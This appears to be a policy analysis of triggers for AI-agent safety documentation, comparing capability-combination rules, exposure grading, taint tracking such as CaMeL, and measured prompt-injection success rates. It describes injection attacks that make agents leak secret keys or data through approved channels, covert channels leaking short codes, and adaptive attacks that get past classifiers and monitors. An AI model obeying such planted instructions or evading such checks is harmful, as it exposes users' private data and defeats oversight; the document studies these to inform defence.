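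Most of the rules prohibited a combination of permissions. For example, they prohibited any app that could detect phone calls, record sound and use the internet, because it could eavesdrop on calls and send out the recordings. They also prohibited any app that could find the phone's location, use the internet and start itself whenever the phone was switched on, because it could track the owner without ever being opened. Other rules covered pairs, such as receiving text messages and writing them to the phone's message store, and one rule prohibited a single debugging permission.

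Enck and colleagues ran Kirin on 311 of the most popular apps in Google's official store. The rules flagged ten apps, about 3% of the sample. Five had functions that the researchers considered dangerous, and the other five held dangerous permissions but had reasonable uses for them. Half of the flags were therefore deserved, whereas in the invented set of assistants roughly one flag in nine points to a flaw.

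Kirin's rules were much narrower than the trifecta. The trifecta's "private data" covers everything from a calendar to a medical record, whereas Kirin's rules treated the microphone and the location sensor separately and were based on what an attacker could do with each in a particular combination. Kirin also checked a fixed list of permissions, which users could not extend by adding new tools.

A similar rule for assistants could flag any agent that reads mail from strangers, opens company files and sends mail without approval. That would probably flag far fewer products, but it would have missed Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could not send mail and leaked data through an image. Enck and colleagues' figures have the same limit, since they don't show how many of the 301 unflagged apps were dangerous in ways that no rule described. Their sample of popular apps in a young store also favored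 the test. The study shows that a combination test need not flag nearly everything, but not how much a selective test misses.

### Flagging only the change that completes the combination

The main reply to the objection is to keep the broad capabilities but change the test. The trigger considered so far is a state test, which looks at the whole assistant with the new feature switched on. A change test flags the feature only if the assistant has all three capabilities with it but not without it. The state test flags the button that sorts Email-Bot's mail by date, while the change test correctly does not.

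The change test can produce far fewer flags than the state test. Suppose an assistant receives ten updates and the third completes the trifecta. The state test flags every update from the third to the tenth, eight in all, while the change test flags only the third. If the other seven only change colours or speed up menus, the change test avoids seven needless flags.

Now suppose the seventh update lets the assistant pay invoices. The state test flags it, along with six updates that didn't matter. The change test doesn't flag it, because the assistant already had private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel. For the same reason, the change test wouldn't flag access to medical records, a second outbound channel, or any later update while the product keeps all three. According to the objection, the prominent agents already have all three. If that is right, the change test would flag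 no further updates to the products most people use while they keep all three.

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 shows how much then depends on whether a release counts as a new product or a feature of an existing one. The agent combined ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks with Operator, an earlier agent that worked a remote browser, and added a terminal for running code and connections to outside accounts. As a new product, it is flagged because it has all three capabilities. As a feature of ChatGPT, it is flagged only if ChatGPT didn't already have all three, and the Index entry for ChatGPT leaves that uncertain. If the agent counts as a feature and ChatGPT already had all three, the change test would have required no safety documentation for a launch that OpenAI considered important enough for a full system card.

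Developers could also exploit the rule. If a developer shipped all three capabilities on the first day with a short launch note, the rule would not require it to document later additions. The rule also has a gap for tools that users add themselves. If the evaluator counts only what the developer built, the user completes the combination and no update triggers the rule. If the evaluator counts everything a user could add, support for MCP completes the combination once, and no tool connected afterwards can trigger the rule.

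One fix would be to flag any update that widens one of the three capabilities, for example by adding a new kind of private data or a new way to send data out. Because almost every update widens something slightly, the evaluator would have to decide how much widening matters, which requires some form of score instead of a yes or no.

### Harm that neither test catches

Flagging fewer assistants would help little if the test also missed harms that people should hear about. Willison soon found a gap even in Meta's broader list. Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted content and the power to change state "safe". Willison objected that this pair can do harm without any private data, and noted that an exception for it would make the rule less simple.

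One of the Meta post's authors replied that an agent without [B] can write and communicate freely, but only where it can't reach anything important to its user's security, such as in a tight sandbox. The author still accepted the criticism of the label, and Meta changed it to "lower risk". On this account, the rule is a minimum for preventing the worst effects of prompt injection and does not guarantee that an agent is secure.

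The reply works better for a design rule than for a trigger. Suppose an assistant reads web pages and posts on a public forum under its user's name. It holds no private data, and few people would call a forum account a sensitive system, but an instruction planted in a web page could still make it publish a libel. An evaluator will flag the assistant only if they think of the libel and therefore call the account sensitive. The result depends on the evaluator foreseeing the harm, yet a large part of what outside readers of safety documentation might spot is harms that nobody at the company foresaw.

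Some attacks need neither an outbound channel nor the power to change anything, because the assistant's answer itself causes the harm. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei found research papers from 14 academic institutions in eight countries that contained hidden instructions telling AI tools to review them favourably. A reviewing assistant that only shows its opinion to an editor has at most two of the listed capabilities under either test. One person who tried the trick on the leading models of the time reported that the models detected the hidden text and did not follow it. The danger may therefore be modest with good models, but an editor would still want to read about it before relying on such a tool.

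Both tests also assume an attacker. One commenter imagined an agent that reads a web page urging visitors to contact their senator, gets confused and emails the senator. The page's owner was addressing human readers and planted nothing for the agent. That agent at least reads untrusted content. Meta's coding agent reads only text from trusted authors, so it satisfies the Rule of Two even though it can access and change live systems. It could still misunderstand an engineer's request and delete the wrong database without any outsider's involvement. If the Rule of Two were the trigger, the agent's developer would not have to produce safety documentation for it.

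## Grading how exposed an assistant is to attackers

A yes-or-no test treats an assistant that reads the whole web and can email anyone the same as one that reads a shared team folder and posts to a single approved channel. The two differ greatly in exposure, meaning how easily attacker-written content can enter an assistant and how freely information can leave it. A graded trigger would measure exposure and require safety documentation only above some level. This trigger is again a reconstruction, since the researchers whose methods it borrows were trying to stop attacks or rank risks and did not propose rules about what developers should publish.

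### Two four-step scales

The scales below are illustrative. They leave out how sensitive the data is and whether anyone can undo the assistant's actions, because those determine how much damage an attack does, not how exposed the assistant is.

| Step | Who can write what the assistant reads | Where the assistant can send information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the user | Nowhere |
| 1 | Colleagues | Destinations the developer has approved |
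| 2 | Anyone with the user's email address | Addresses supplied by the user or a search engine |
| 3 | Anyone on the web | Any address, including one the model makes up |

ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Claude Code, the three products that the trifecta clearly flags, would probably all reach step 3 on both scales in ordinary use. Grading therefore doesn't distinguish between the most prominent agents. It is more useful for office assistants that read some outside material and have limited ways to send data out.

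### Whether a stranger's words reach the outgoing message

The scales describe separately how untrusted content enters an assistant and how data leaves it, but the two may be unconnected in a given assistant. For example, it might summarise a newsletter on the screen and, as a separate job, send a colleague a file that the user named. Taint tracking can reveal a connection by labelling each piece of data by origin and passing the label on to whatever the system derives from that data. Just before a message goes out, a program can then check whether untrusted content influenced the recipient or the text.

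Taint tracking is a form of information-flow control, which *SPA* (2026) explains uses two kinds of label. Confidentiality labels record how sensitive information is, to keep it from people who shouldn't have it. Integrity labels record how trustworthy it is, to keep doubtful data from influencing important actions. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) concludes that unsafe behaviour can arise from data's influence on actions, not only from its content. For example, an attacker's email address is harmless as text but dangerous if an assistant sends a file to it.

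Labels can also follow a stranger's text through saved memory into a later session. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) compared ways to protect the data that agents handle, and only information-flow control covered both leaks assembled from separately harmless pieces and leaks through inference across sessions.

### How CaMeL checks an email

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) shows how this works in an assistant. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models. One plans the work and uses the tools but never receives untrusted text, while the other, which is quarantined, processes that text but has no tools.

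DeepMind's researchers found a gap in that idea. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an attacker who has tampered with the notes can substitute their own. The assistant still follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL closes the gap by tracking where the address came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through a similar request, to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

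1. The planning model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches tags that record its source and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an email address. The interpreter accepts nothing else.
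4. Because the address came from the email, the interpreter treats it as untrusted too. The subject and text of the reminder came from the user's request, so they don't inherit that label.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks whether the recipient is someone the user's rules already trust. If not, it can ask the user to approve the message.

A planted instruction can change the address in step 3, but it can't add a step that searches the inbox for passwords, because the model that writes the steps never reads the instruction. This assistant and an ordinary email agent with the same tools both have the full trifecta, but taint tracking distinguishes them.

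Willison called CaMeL the first mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, and admitted he liked it partly because it built on his own work. The DeepMind paper on CaMeL says prompt injection is not fully solved. Somebody has to write and maintain the rules, and the user still has to approve unfamiliar recipients.

The method also depends on keeping the two models apart. In an ordinary assistant, one model reads everything together. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that developers must then assume the output carries every label attached to the input, because nobody can yet trace labels precisely through a language model. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that the combined label quickly becomes too restrictive. Once such an assistant has opened one email from a stranger, everything it writes afterwards counts as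 tainted, and taint tracking gives the same result as the trifecta. If taint tracking were used to trigger safety documentation, it would exempt only developers who had rebuilt their product around it.

### Trust scores instead of labels

CaMeL's default rules have also been criticized as too coarse. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, argue that many of the tasks it fails to complete are safe, and that it blocks them because it treats all untrusted inputs as equally risky. They propose a basic check for read-only actions on open data, a quick confirmation for changes within the user's own environment, and full checks for irreversible or externally visible actions such as sending email. They add that such tiers preserve over 90% of legitimate work, but this figure comes from general research on access control, not a test of CaMeL.

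One participant in the November 2025 discussion of the Rule of Two wanted to replace yes-or-no labels with scores, because under strict labels most tasks could never run unattended. Inputs would get a trust score, which human review could improve, and data would get a sensitivity score. In the participant's example, browser tab titles get the worst trust score because any website can set them. Cutting each title to the part visible on the tab might improve the score enough for use with mildly sensitive data. A shorter title gives an attacker less room, but a few words can still hold an instruction.

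*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes a related proposal for soft labels, which would estimate how much information an output carries about a labelled input. If an assistant reads a long confidential email and replies only that Tuesday works, the reply reveals little of the email, and a soft label could reflect that.

Such estimates are hard to turn into a common standard. *GIF* (2026) describes a system that scores how strongly earlier text influenced a word of output. Its evaluation uses rankings instead of the raw scores because the scores are not calibrated across the systems that check policies. A threshold of, say, 0.6 could mean different things in two products.

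Ordered levels avoid this difficulty. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds to CaMeL a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. The check ranks data in four levels, from most to least trusted: fixed text in the plan, the user's input, output from outside tools, and output from the quarantined model. A value derived from several sources takes the level of the least trusted one. Bob's address would fall to the bottom level, and a rule that messages go only to trusted recipients would reject the plan. *APPA* (2026) similarly assigns data to ordered trust levels and can set a minimum level for sensitive destinations.

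### ASTELD and schemes with published weights

Published schemes for grading whole agents cover much more than exposure. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents on six axes. Its case study is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp.

| Axis | OpenClaw's rating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A1 | One long-running program does everything |
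| Security | S2 | Approval prompts, and patches after problems appear |
| Tool integration | T2 | Plugins from a marketplace |
| Execution | E1 | A single agent working in a loop |
| Level of autonomy | L2/L4 | Designed to ask before each action, but many users turn this off |
| Deployment | D1 | Runs on the user's device |

ASTELD gave each of eight platforms a different profile, so it does distinguish between agents. But no axis records who can write the content an agent reads, or where the agent can send information. The deployment rating can also mislead about exposure. OpenClaw is rated as local, yet Li and colleagues report that about 500,000 copies were reachable from the internet in March 2026. Several axes also use categories with no natural order. For example, a plugin marketplace is not "more" than a fixed set of tools. Li and colleagues impose no universal ranking, so anyone using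 ASTELD as a trigger would have to decide which profiles require documentation.

Other schemes do produce a total. *KYA* (2026) scores a loan-reviewing agent by adding points, including 30 for working without supervision, 20 for handling financial data, 12 for a tool reserved for administrators and 6 for a tool that can write. It also applies a multiplier of 1.25 because the agent combines the administrators' tool with financial data. The agent scores 77, which counts as high. An agent that only checks identity records scores 42, or medium, partly because it comes from a third party (20 points) and sees personal data (15 points). Publishing the weights allows outsiders to dispute them, and a reasonable person could instead give financial data 30 points and unsupervised work 20.

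In March 2026 OWASP published version 0.8 of AIVSS, a scoring system for security flaws in agents:

score = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

B is the flaw's severity on a standard scale from 0 to 10. F is the sum of ten equally weighted factors, such as autonomy, tools and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T reflects how far attackers have progressed in exploiting the flaw and is 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an attack. M can lower the score if there are safeguards.

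A flaw with B = 6, T = 0.97 and no reward for safeguards scores 6.8 if F is 2, which OWASP calls medium, and 7.2 if F is 3, which is high. An assessor can therefore change the category by rescoring one factor, such as memory, from absent to full. AIVSS also needs a flaw to start from, so it cannot grade a new feature in which nobody has found one.

An average score can hide a serious exposure. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and averages the results. An agent that scores 3 on one dimension and 1 on the other eleven averages 1.17, barely above the minimum, so the framework also keeps the highest single score. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) includes external exposure among its six inputs. Its score is meant to help sort agents and notice changes, not to replace expert review.

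### When adding and multiplying disagree

Combining the two exposure scales into one number causes problems. Here are four hypothetical assistants, all with access to private data. The web reader can open any page, but its only output is plain text shown to its user. The team assistant reads colleagues' documents and posts to approved destinations. The support assistant reads mail from the public and also posts to approved destinations. Email-Bot, from Meta's example, reads mail from anyone and can write to any address.

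| Assistant | Way in | Way out | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web reader | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Team assistant | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Support assistant | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Email-Bot | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The web reader ranks above the team assistant if the scores are added, and below it if they are multiplied. Multiplying makes more sense for data theft, because an attacker can't steal data through an assistant that has no way to send data out. If colleagues count as possible attackers, a product of at least 1 flags exactly the assistants that the trifecta flags.

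But the product depends on how the steps are numbered. If the same steps are numbered 1 to 4, the web reader gets 4 × 1 and the team assistant 2 × 2, so they tie. The scale is ordinal, meaning it ranks the steps but doesn't measure the distances between them. Nothing establishes that going from colleagues to anyone with an email address adds as much risk as going from there to the whole web. OWASP tells users not to average AIVSS scores because they are ordinal, yet the AIVSS formula adds and multiplies factor scores that are also ordinal.

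The threshold matters as much as the formula. If a sum of 3 or more triggers documentation, only the team assistant's developer is exempt. If the threshold is 4, the developers of the web reader and the support assistant are exempt too. Of the 16 possible combinations of steps, a threshold of 3 flags ten and a threshold of 4 flags six.

A rule can avoid the arithmetic by setting a minimum on each scale, such as step 2 on the inbound scale and step 1 on the outbound scale. This flags the support assistant and Email-Bot however anyone numbers the steps, but it is still a capability-combination test, with a narrower definition of untrusted content. Any trigger must give a yes or a no, so the scales are most useful for getting the developer and the public to agree on the threshold.

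### Approved destinations and short secrets

The scale for how data can leave an assistant rates approved destinations as fairly safe, but several known leaks cast doubt on that. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which leaked data through an approved site, would get the same grades as the support assistant. A documentation trigger that required the grades to have a product of 3 would have missed it.

A grade can also become wrong even if the product doesn't change. Willison explains that one of the image addresses approved for Salesforce's Agentforce had expired, so the researchers registered it themselves. The default list in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, included a site where anyone can create an address and read whatever arrives there. In Notion, a note-taking product, an attacker could send data out through the search tool, which an evaluator might not have counted as a way out.

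Even a properly restricted channel can leak a short secret. If a secret has N possible values and each message can take k forms, an attacker needs about

log N ÷ log k

messages, rounded up. A six-digit login code has a million possible values. Suppose a hijacked assistant may open any of 1,000 fixed pages, and the attacker can see which ones it opens. One visit can distinguish 1,000 values and two visits a million, so two visits give away the code.

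Tallam and Miller describe narrower channels that CaMeL does not block by itself. A program can reveal a secret number by repeating a harmless request that many times, or it can produce an error only when the secret meets some condition. Such an error reveals one bit per run, so an attacker needs about 20 runs to get the login code but eight billion to get a one-gigabyte mail archive. Limiting an attacker to this channel therefore protects the archive adequately but barely protects the code. Claude's restricted web access also leaked short secrets, in this case a few personal details, before Anthropic closed the gap reported in July 2026.

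### Who assigns the grades

Developers would grade their own products, and they would have a reason to choose the lower step in doubtful cases. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a scheme with examples from finance, has the head of the business line assign an agent's impact score and the chief risk officer countersign it. Both work for the company that wants to use the agent. *KYA* lets customers lower the threshold for a "critical" rating but never raise it. This prevents them from avoiding the rating by changing the threshold, but optimistic inputs could still keep a score below it.

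Outsiders can't easily check the grades either. Help pages seldom list approved destinations, and they are even less likely to show whether taint tracking works as described. A graded trigger could therefore assume step 3 on the way out unless the developer publishes evidence for a lower step. To get an exemption, the developer of an inbox assistant with CaMeL-style checks would then have to describe those checks, ideally with results from attacks on them. That description would already make up much of the safety documentation.

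## Measuring how often attacks succeed

A developer who attacks its own assistant to earn an exemption measures the share of attacks that succeed. A trigger could use that rate directly, requiring safety documentation whenever it passed some limit, regardless of what the assistant could do or how exposed it was. Researchers and companies publish attack success rates to compare models or defend a product, so using them as a trigger is again a reconstruction.

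The case for a trigger based on measured attack success rates is that assistants with identical capabilities can differ greatly in how often attackers get through. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results for several models tested against the same set of planted instructions. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna, a less capable variant of the same release. Any of the four could run Email-Bot, and the trifecta would flag all four versions. The security writer Bruce Schneier, who quoted these figures with approval, holds in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". A trigger based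 on measured rates would give developers credit for those cases.

The collection is a benchmark that Gray Swan, a security firm, built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers, including Anthropic. Contestants in a competition wrote attacks for 28 scenarios in which an agent was coding, using other tools or operating a computer through its screen. An attack counted if it led the agent to do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money. The organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked on a range of models. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other developers' models through their public services, which may have had some. Any effect of this difference would favour the other developers' models.

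### From 88% to 2%

Rates can be far higher than any of these. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) built an agent around qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and put a user's secret key in the text it was working with. When the user asks for a summary of a web page, the agent automatically fetches the page, and instructions in its title, description, body or link text tell the agent to send the key to the attacker's server. A request reached that server in 423 of 480 attack runs (88.1%). None did in 120 control runs with harmless pages, so the planted text almost certainly caused the leaks. The user's summary looked normal in 95% of the successful attacks.

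Even this figure depends on what counts as success. Lan and colleagues counted any request to the attacker's server, whether or not it carried the key. With instructions on the page to send the key in one piece, the first request carried sensitive data in 96.7% of runs. That fell to 26.3% when the instructions were to send four pieces in separate requests.

The two tests have little in common beyond the type of attack:

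| | Silent Egress | Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | One blunt instruction, placed in different parts of a page | 1,130 competition entries that worked on a range of models |
| Task | Summarise this page | 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use |
| Private data | A key in plain view of the model | Varies by scenario |
| Success | Any request to the attacker's server | An irreversible harmful action |
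| Result | 88.1% per run | 0.2% for one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |

The ratio of the two results would be meaningless. Lan and colleagues call their setup favourable to the attacker, because the agent had only minimal instructions and the secret was right in front of it. They also call their rates a lower bound, because a cleverer attacker would have written better instructions. Both points are fair, and finding out which effect is larger would require running the same test on other models. Lan and colleagues did not test commercial models, partly to avoid breaching terms of service. They suspected that larger models might be more vulnerable, since a model that follows instructions more reliably may also follow an attacker's. The July figures suggest the opposite, since Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 variants, was also the hardest of them to attack.

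So the Gray Swan benchmark alone is better evidence that assistants with identical capabilities can have very different attack success rates, because it used the same attacks on every assistant. A documentation trigger based on success rates would need a common test like this, so that developers couldn't pick easy attacks.

### One attempt or fifteen

"Attack success rate" can mean the share of single attempts that work or the share of scenarios in which at least one of several attempts works. Suppose that in scenario i each attempt succeeds with probability pᵢ. The rate per attempt is the average of pᵢ over all scenarios. The rate within k attempts is the average of

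1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

which, as with the 99% filter, assumes that the attempts are independent.

If every scenario were equally hard, anyone could work out the second rate from the first. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate for a single attempt was 3.1%, so an attacker with 15 attempts should succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵ ≈ 0.38

but Anthropic reports 20.0%, only about half of that.

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. As a hypothetical example, if attacks succeeded on 14.5% of attempts in six of the 28 scenarios and never in the other 22, the average success rate per attempt would be 3.1%, and the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts would be 19.4%. Both are close to the reported figures. In the six weak scenarios, the attacker would nearly always succeed by the fifteenth attempt, while in the rest more attempts wouldn't help. Similarity between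 attacks could have the same effect if a model that ignores one attack tends to ignore others like it.

The gap between predicted and measured success rates widens with more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If all scenarios were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent, the 4.7% rate would imply 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

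Opus 5 is a starker example. In a separate test of computer use, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times, all in a single scenario. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the 0.54% average doesn't describe any of the 14.

For a trigger, the choice of k can decide the outcome. Under a limit of 5%, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt on its rate for one attempt and far over the limit on its rate for 15. Anthropic argues that allowing many attempts is unrealistically generous to the attacker, since real attackers don't know exactly how their target has set up the assistant and risk detection each time they try. That is reasonable for an attack on one particular person, but an attacker may not care whose inbox it is. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1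 describes one email going to a thousand inboxes. If each assistant obeys it 0.2% of the time, the attacker can expect two victims without trying anyone twice. If all thousand people happen to use the product in a way that matches a weak scenario, with a rate of 7.5%, the attacker can expect 75.

### No successes in 720 attempts

The strongest published result for a product is for Claude Code's auto mode, in which software approves the agent's actions. Willison quotes a tweet suggesting that Anthropic should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". If that were right, a test based on the trifecta would flag a danger that no longer existed in Claude Code, and a trigger based on attack success rates would correctly not require safety documentation for it.

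*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes its test in enough detail to judge it. Auto mode uses probes to scan what the agent reads for planted instructions, and a classifier, a small program that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, to check what the agent is about to do. Trajectory Labs did not show Anthropic its 72 scenarios, and ran each one ten times. An attack succeeded if it did something irreversible, such as stealing data or committing financial fraud. No attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's rival coding agent, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with the equivalent setting on and 19.03% with full access.

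Zero successes don't establish a rate of zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is

(1 − r)ⁿ

and the highest rate that still leaves this chance at 5% is roughly 3 ÷ n. With n = 720 that comes to about 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario may be ten repetitions of nearly the same event, as Opus 5's single weak scenario suggests. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the limit is about 4%. The truth probably lies between the two. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, for example, the 720 attempts are worth about 131 independent ones, and the limit is 2.3%. Even these limits apply only to attacks like the ones Trajectory Labs wrote.

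Also, Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, rather than against the systems being tested. Anthropic presents this as a strength because every model in the comparison then faced unfamiliar attacks. This does make the comparison fairer, but an attacker who wants to get past auto mode would practise on it.

According to the article, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average even with no permission checks. If that average covers the same three models at 720 attempts each, it amounts to two successes in 2,160. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to stop, so the zero result can't show how much it would stop if the model did fall for an attack.

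Two other results in the same article give a better idea of how often auto mode fails to stop a dangerous action. Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones the classifier would miss. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after seeing some of the attacks, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate study with human testers, auto mode failed to block 11% of plainly dangerous commands. Auto mode's failure rate is therefore 0%, 7% or 11%, depending on what counts as a failure. All three figures are valid. Trajectory Labs, which found the 0% rate, tested the model and its safeguards together, while the other two tests started from an action that was already dangerous. A developer choosing a figure to compare with a limit would understandably choose 0%.

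Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that beat auto mode in most of his runs. But Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, notes that Rehberger ran each version only five times, and Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepts that the attack was not a classic prompt injection.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

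Many assistants rely on a person to approve their actions, so an attack success rate for such an assistant should take that person's decisions into account. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers refused, which is the 13.6% that Willison relayed. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused.

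Testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This supports the worry, shared by Meta and its critics, that users confirm warnings without reading them.

The testers worked on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment set up for the study, so approving a bad command did them no harm. A programmer with a production database at stake might be more careful. Anthropic's data from ordinary use doesn't show whether this is true. Users approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are probably harmless. Users evidently read some of what they are shown, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

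If the study is right, human approval has little effect on how often attacks succeed. Suppose a hijacked model attempts a harmful action in 2% of attacks and the user refuses 13.6% of those actions. Attacks then succeed 1.7% of the time instead of 2%. Under a trigger based on measured success rates, the supervision that satisfies Meta's Rule of Two would therefore make almost no difference. That seems right for a documentation rule, though the exact size of the difference depends on a single company's study.

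### What happens when attackers adapt

Published attack success rates tend to come from attacks that were not designed for the defence being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested how much this matters. They used 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves persuade a model to break its rules. Some of the defences reword the prompt, some retrain the model, and some screen incoming text with a separate model. For most of them, the published attack success rate was near zero.

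Nasr and colleagues then tailored attacks to each defence. They used the model's internal calculations to adjust the wording of attacks, trained an attacking model by rewarding it for successes, and ran automated searches that kept rewriting the most promising attempts. They also used a competition with about 500 human participants and a $20,000 prize fund. The success rate rose above 90% against most of the 12 defences, and the human contestants together beat every defence they faced.

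These attackers had more computing power than an ordinary criminal would, and knew more about their targets. The paper therefore doesn't predict how often attacks on a shipped product succeed. But it does make a low reported rate weaker evidence that a product is safe, because the 12 defences had low reported rates too. Anthropic's system cards cite the paper as a reason not to rely on fixed collections of attacks.

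Its own figures for Opus 5 soon illustrated the point. In July Boris Cherny of Anthropic described Opus 5, in a remark that Willison (2026) quotes, as "our least prompt injectable model yet". By September the same model had these results, all with extended thinking, meaning that the model reasons before it acts:

| Test of Opus 5 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 0.2% | 0.4% |
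| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Coding, original attacker, share of attempts | 0.56% | 2.68% |
| Coding, original attacker, scenarios broken | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, share of attempts | Not tested | 90.93% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, with probes on | Not tested | 18.21% |

In the coding tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. The stronger version, which had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, broke all 40 scenarios at least once, even with the probes on. Anthropic considers this a stress test that gives the attacker unrealistic advantages, since Gray Swan had trained it on the same scenarios used in the test. But Gray Swan had also trained the original attacker on the test scenarios, and that version had succeeded in barely one attempt in 200.

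The smaller increases have more than one cause. Gray Swan had enlarged its benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic had also begun to include a product feature in the tests that has an older model, Opus 4.8, answer when a classifier blocks a request as a possible cybersecurity risk. In the coding test with the original attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests to Opus 5 that got a valid response, so the older model probably caused some of the rise from 0.56% to 2.68%. However, Anthropic says that some of the stronger attacker's successes were against Opus 5 itself.

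Gray Swan found that some figures were wrong because it had labelled certain tests "without thinking" when they were run with thinking on. In the computer-use test, the reported attack success rate for Opus 5 without thinking rose from 0.39% in July to 3.57% in September. The September figure also includes the fallback to older models, so the correction may not explain the whole difference.

Suppose safety documentation had been required for any model with an attack success rate above 3% within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. Opus 5 would have been exempt in July and over the limit in September, although Anthropic had not launched a new feature or a new version of the model. A trigger that applies only at launch would have missed the change. To catch it, someone would have to retest every exempt product whenever attackers improved, and a developer could then owe documentation because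 of somebody else's research.

A stronger attacker can even reverse the order of two models. The original coding attacker had a success rate of 9.26% against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5, while the stronger attacker's rates were 56.87% against Fable 5.1 and 90.93% against Opus 5. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Fable 5.1 was the most robust model that Anthropic had tested, with an attack success rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts.

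Newer models tend to improve on a fixed test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published later in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it includes, but also warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings. Tests also become too easy over time. Anthropic has stopped reporting an older Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had reached or nearly reached the best possible score for several releases in a row. If a rule had named that benchmark as the official test, every recent Claude model would have passed easily, including Opus 4.8, even though 31.5% of browser attacks succeeded against it in July.

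### A model's rate and a product's rate

The July figures for one model, Claude Mythos 5, range from 0% to almost 30%. Gray Swan's coding attacker succeeded in 0.45% of its attempts. Professional testers' attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time when the model was using a browser inside Claude Cowork with the safeguards off, and none succeeded with auto mode on. VentureBeat found a similar spread in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6. None of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model was operating a computer through its screen, the success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt, and by the 200th it was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

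A company that builds an assistant on one of these models therefore can't copy its rate from the model's system card. Anthropic's own customers may not find their configuration there either. Cowork always runs its probes, so anyone who hadn't switched auto mode on had probes without auto mode, and neither the July nor the September results for browser use include that combination. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5's rate in the browser is zero only with auto mode on and 3.7% without it, but the 3.7% was measured without probes, so it never applied to Cowork users.

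In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It added a note to the August article saying its data was specifically for Claude Code. The 720 attempts therefore can't support an exemption for the other apps.

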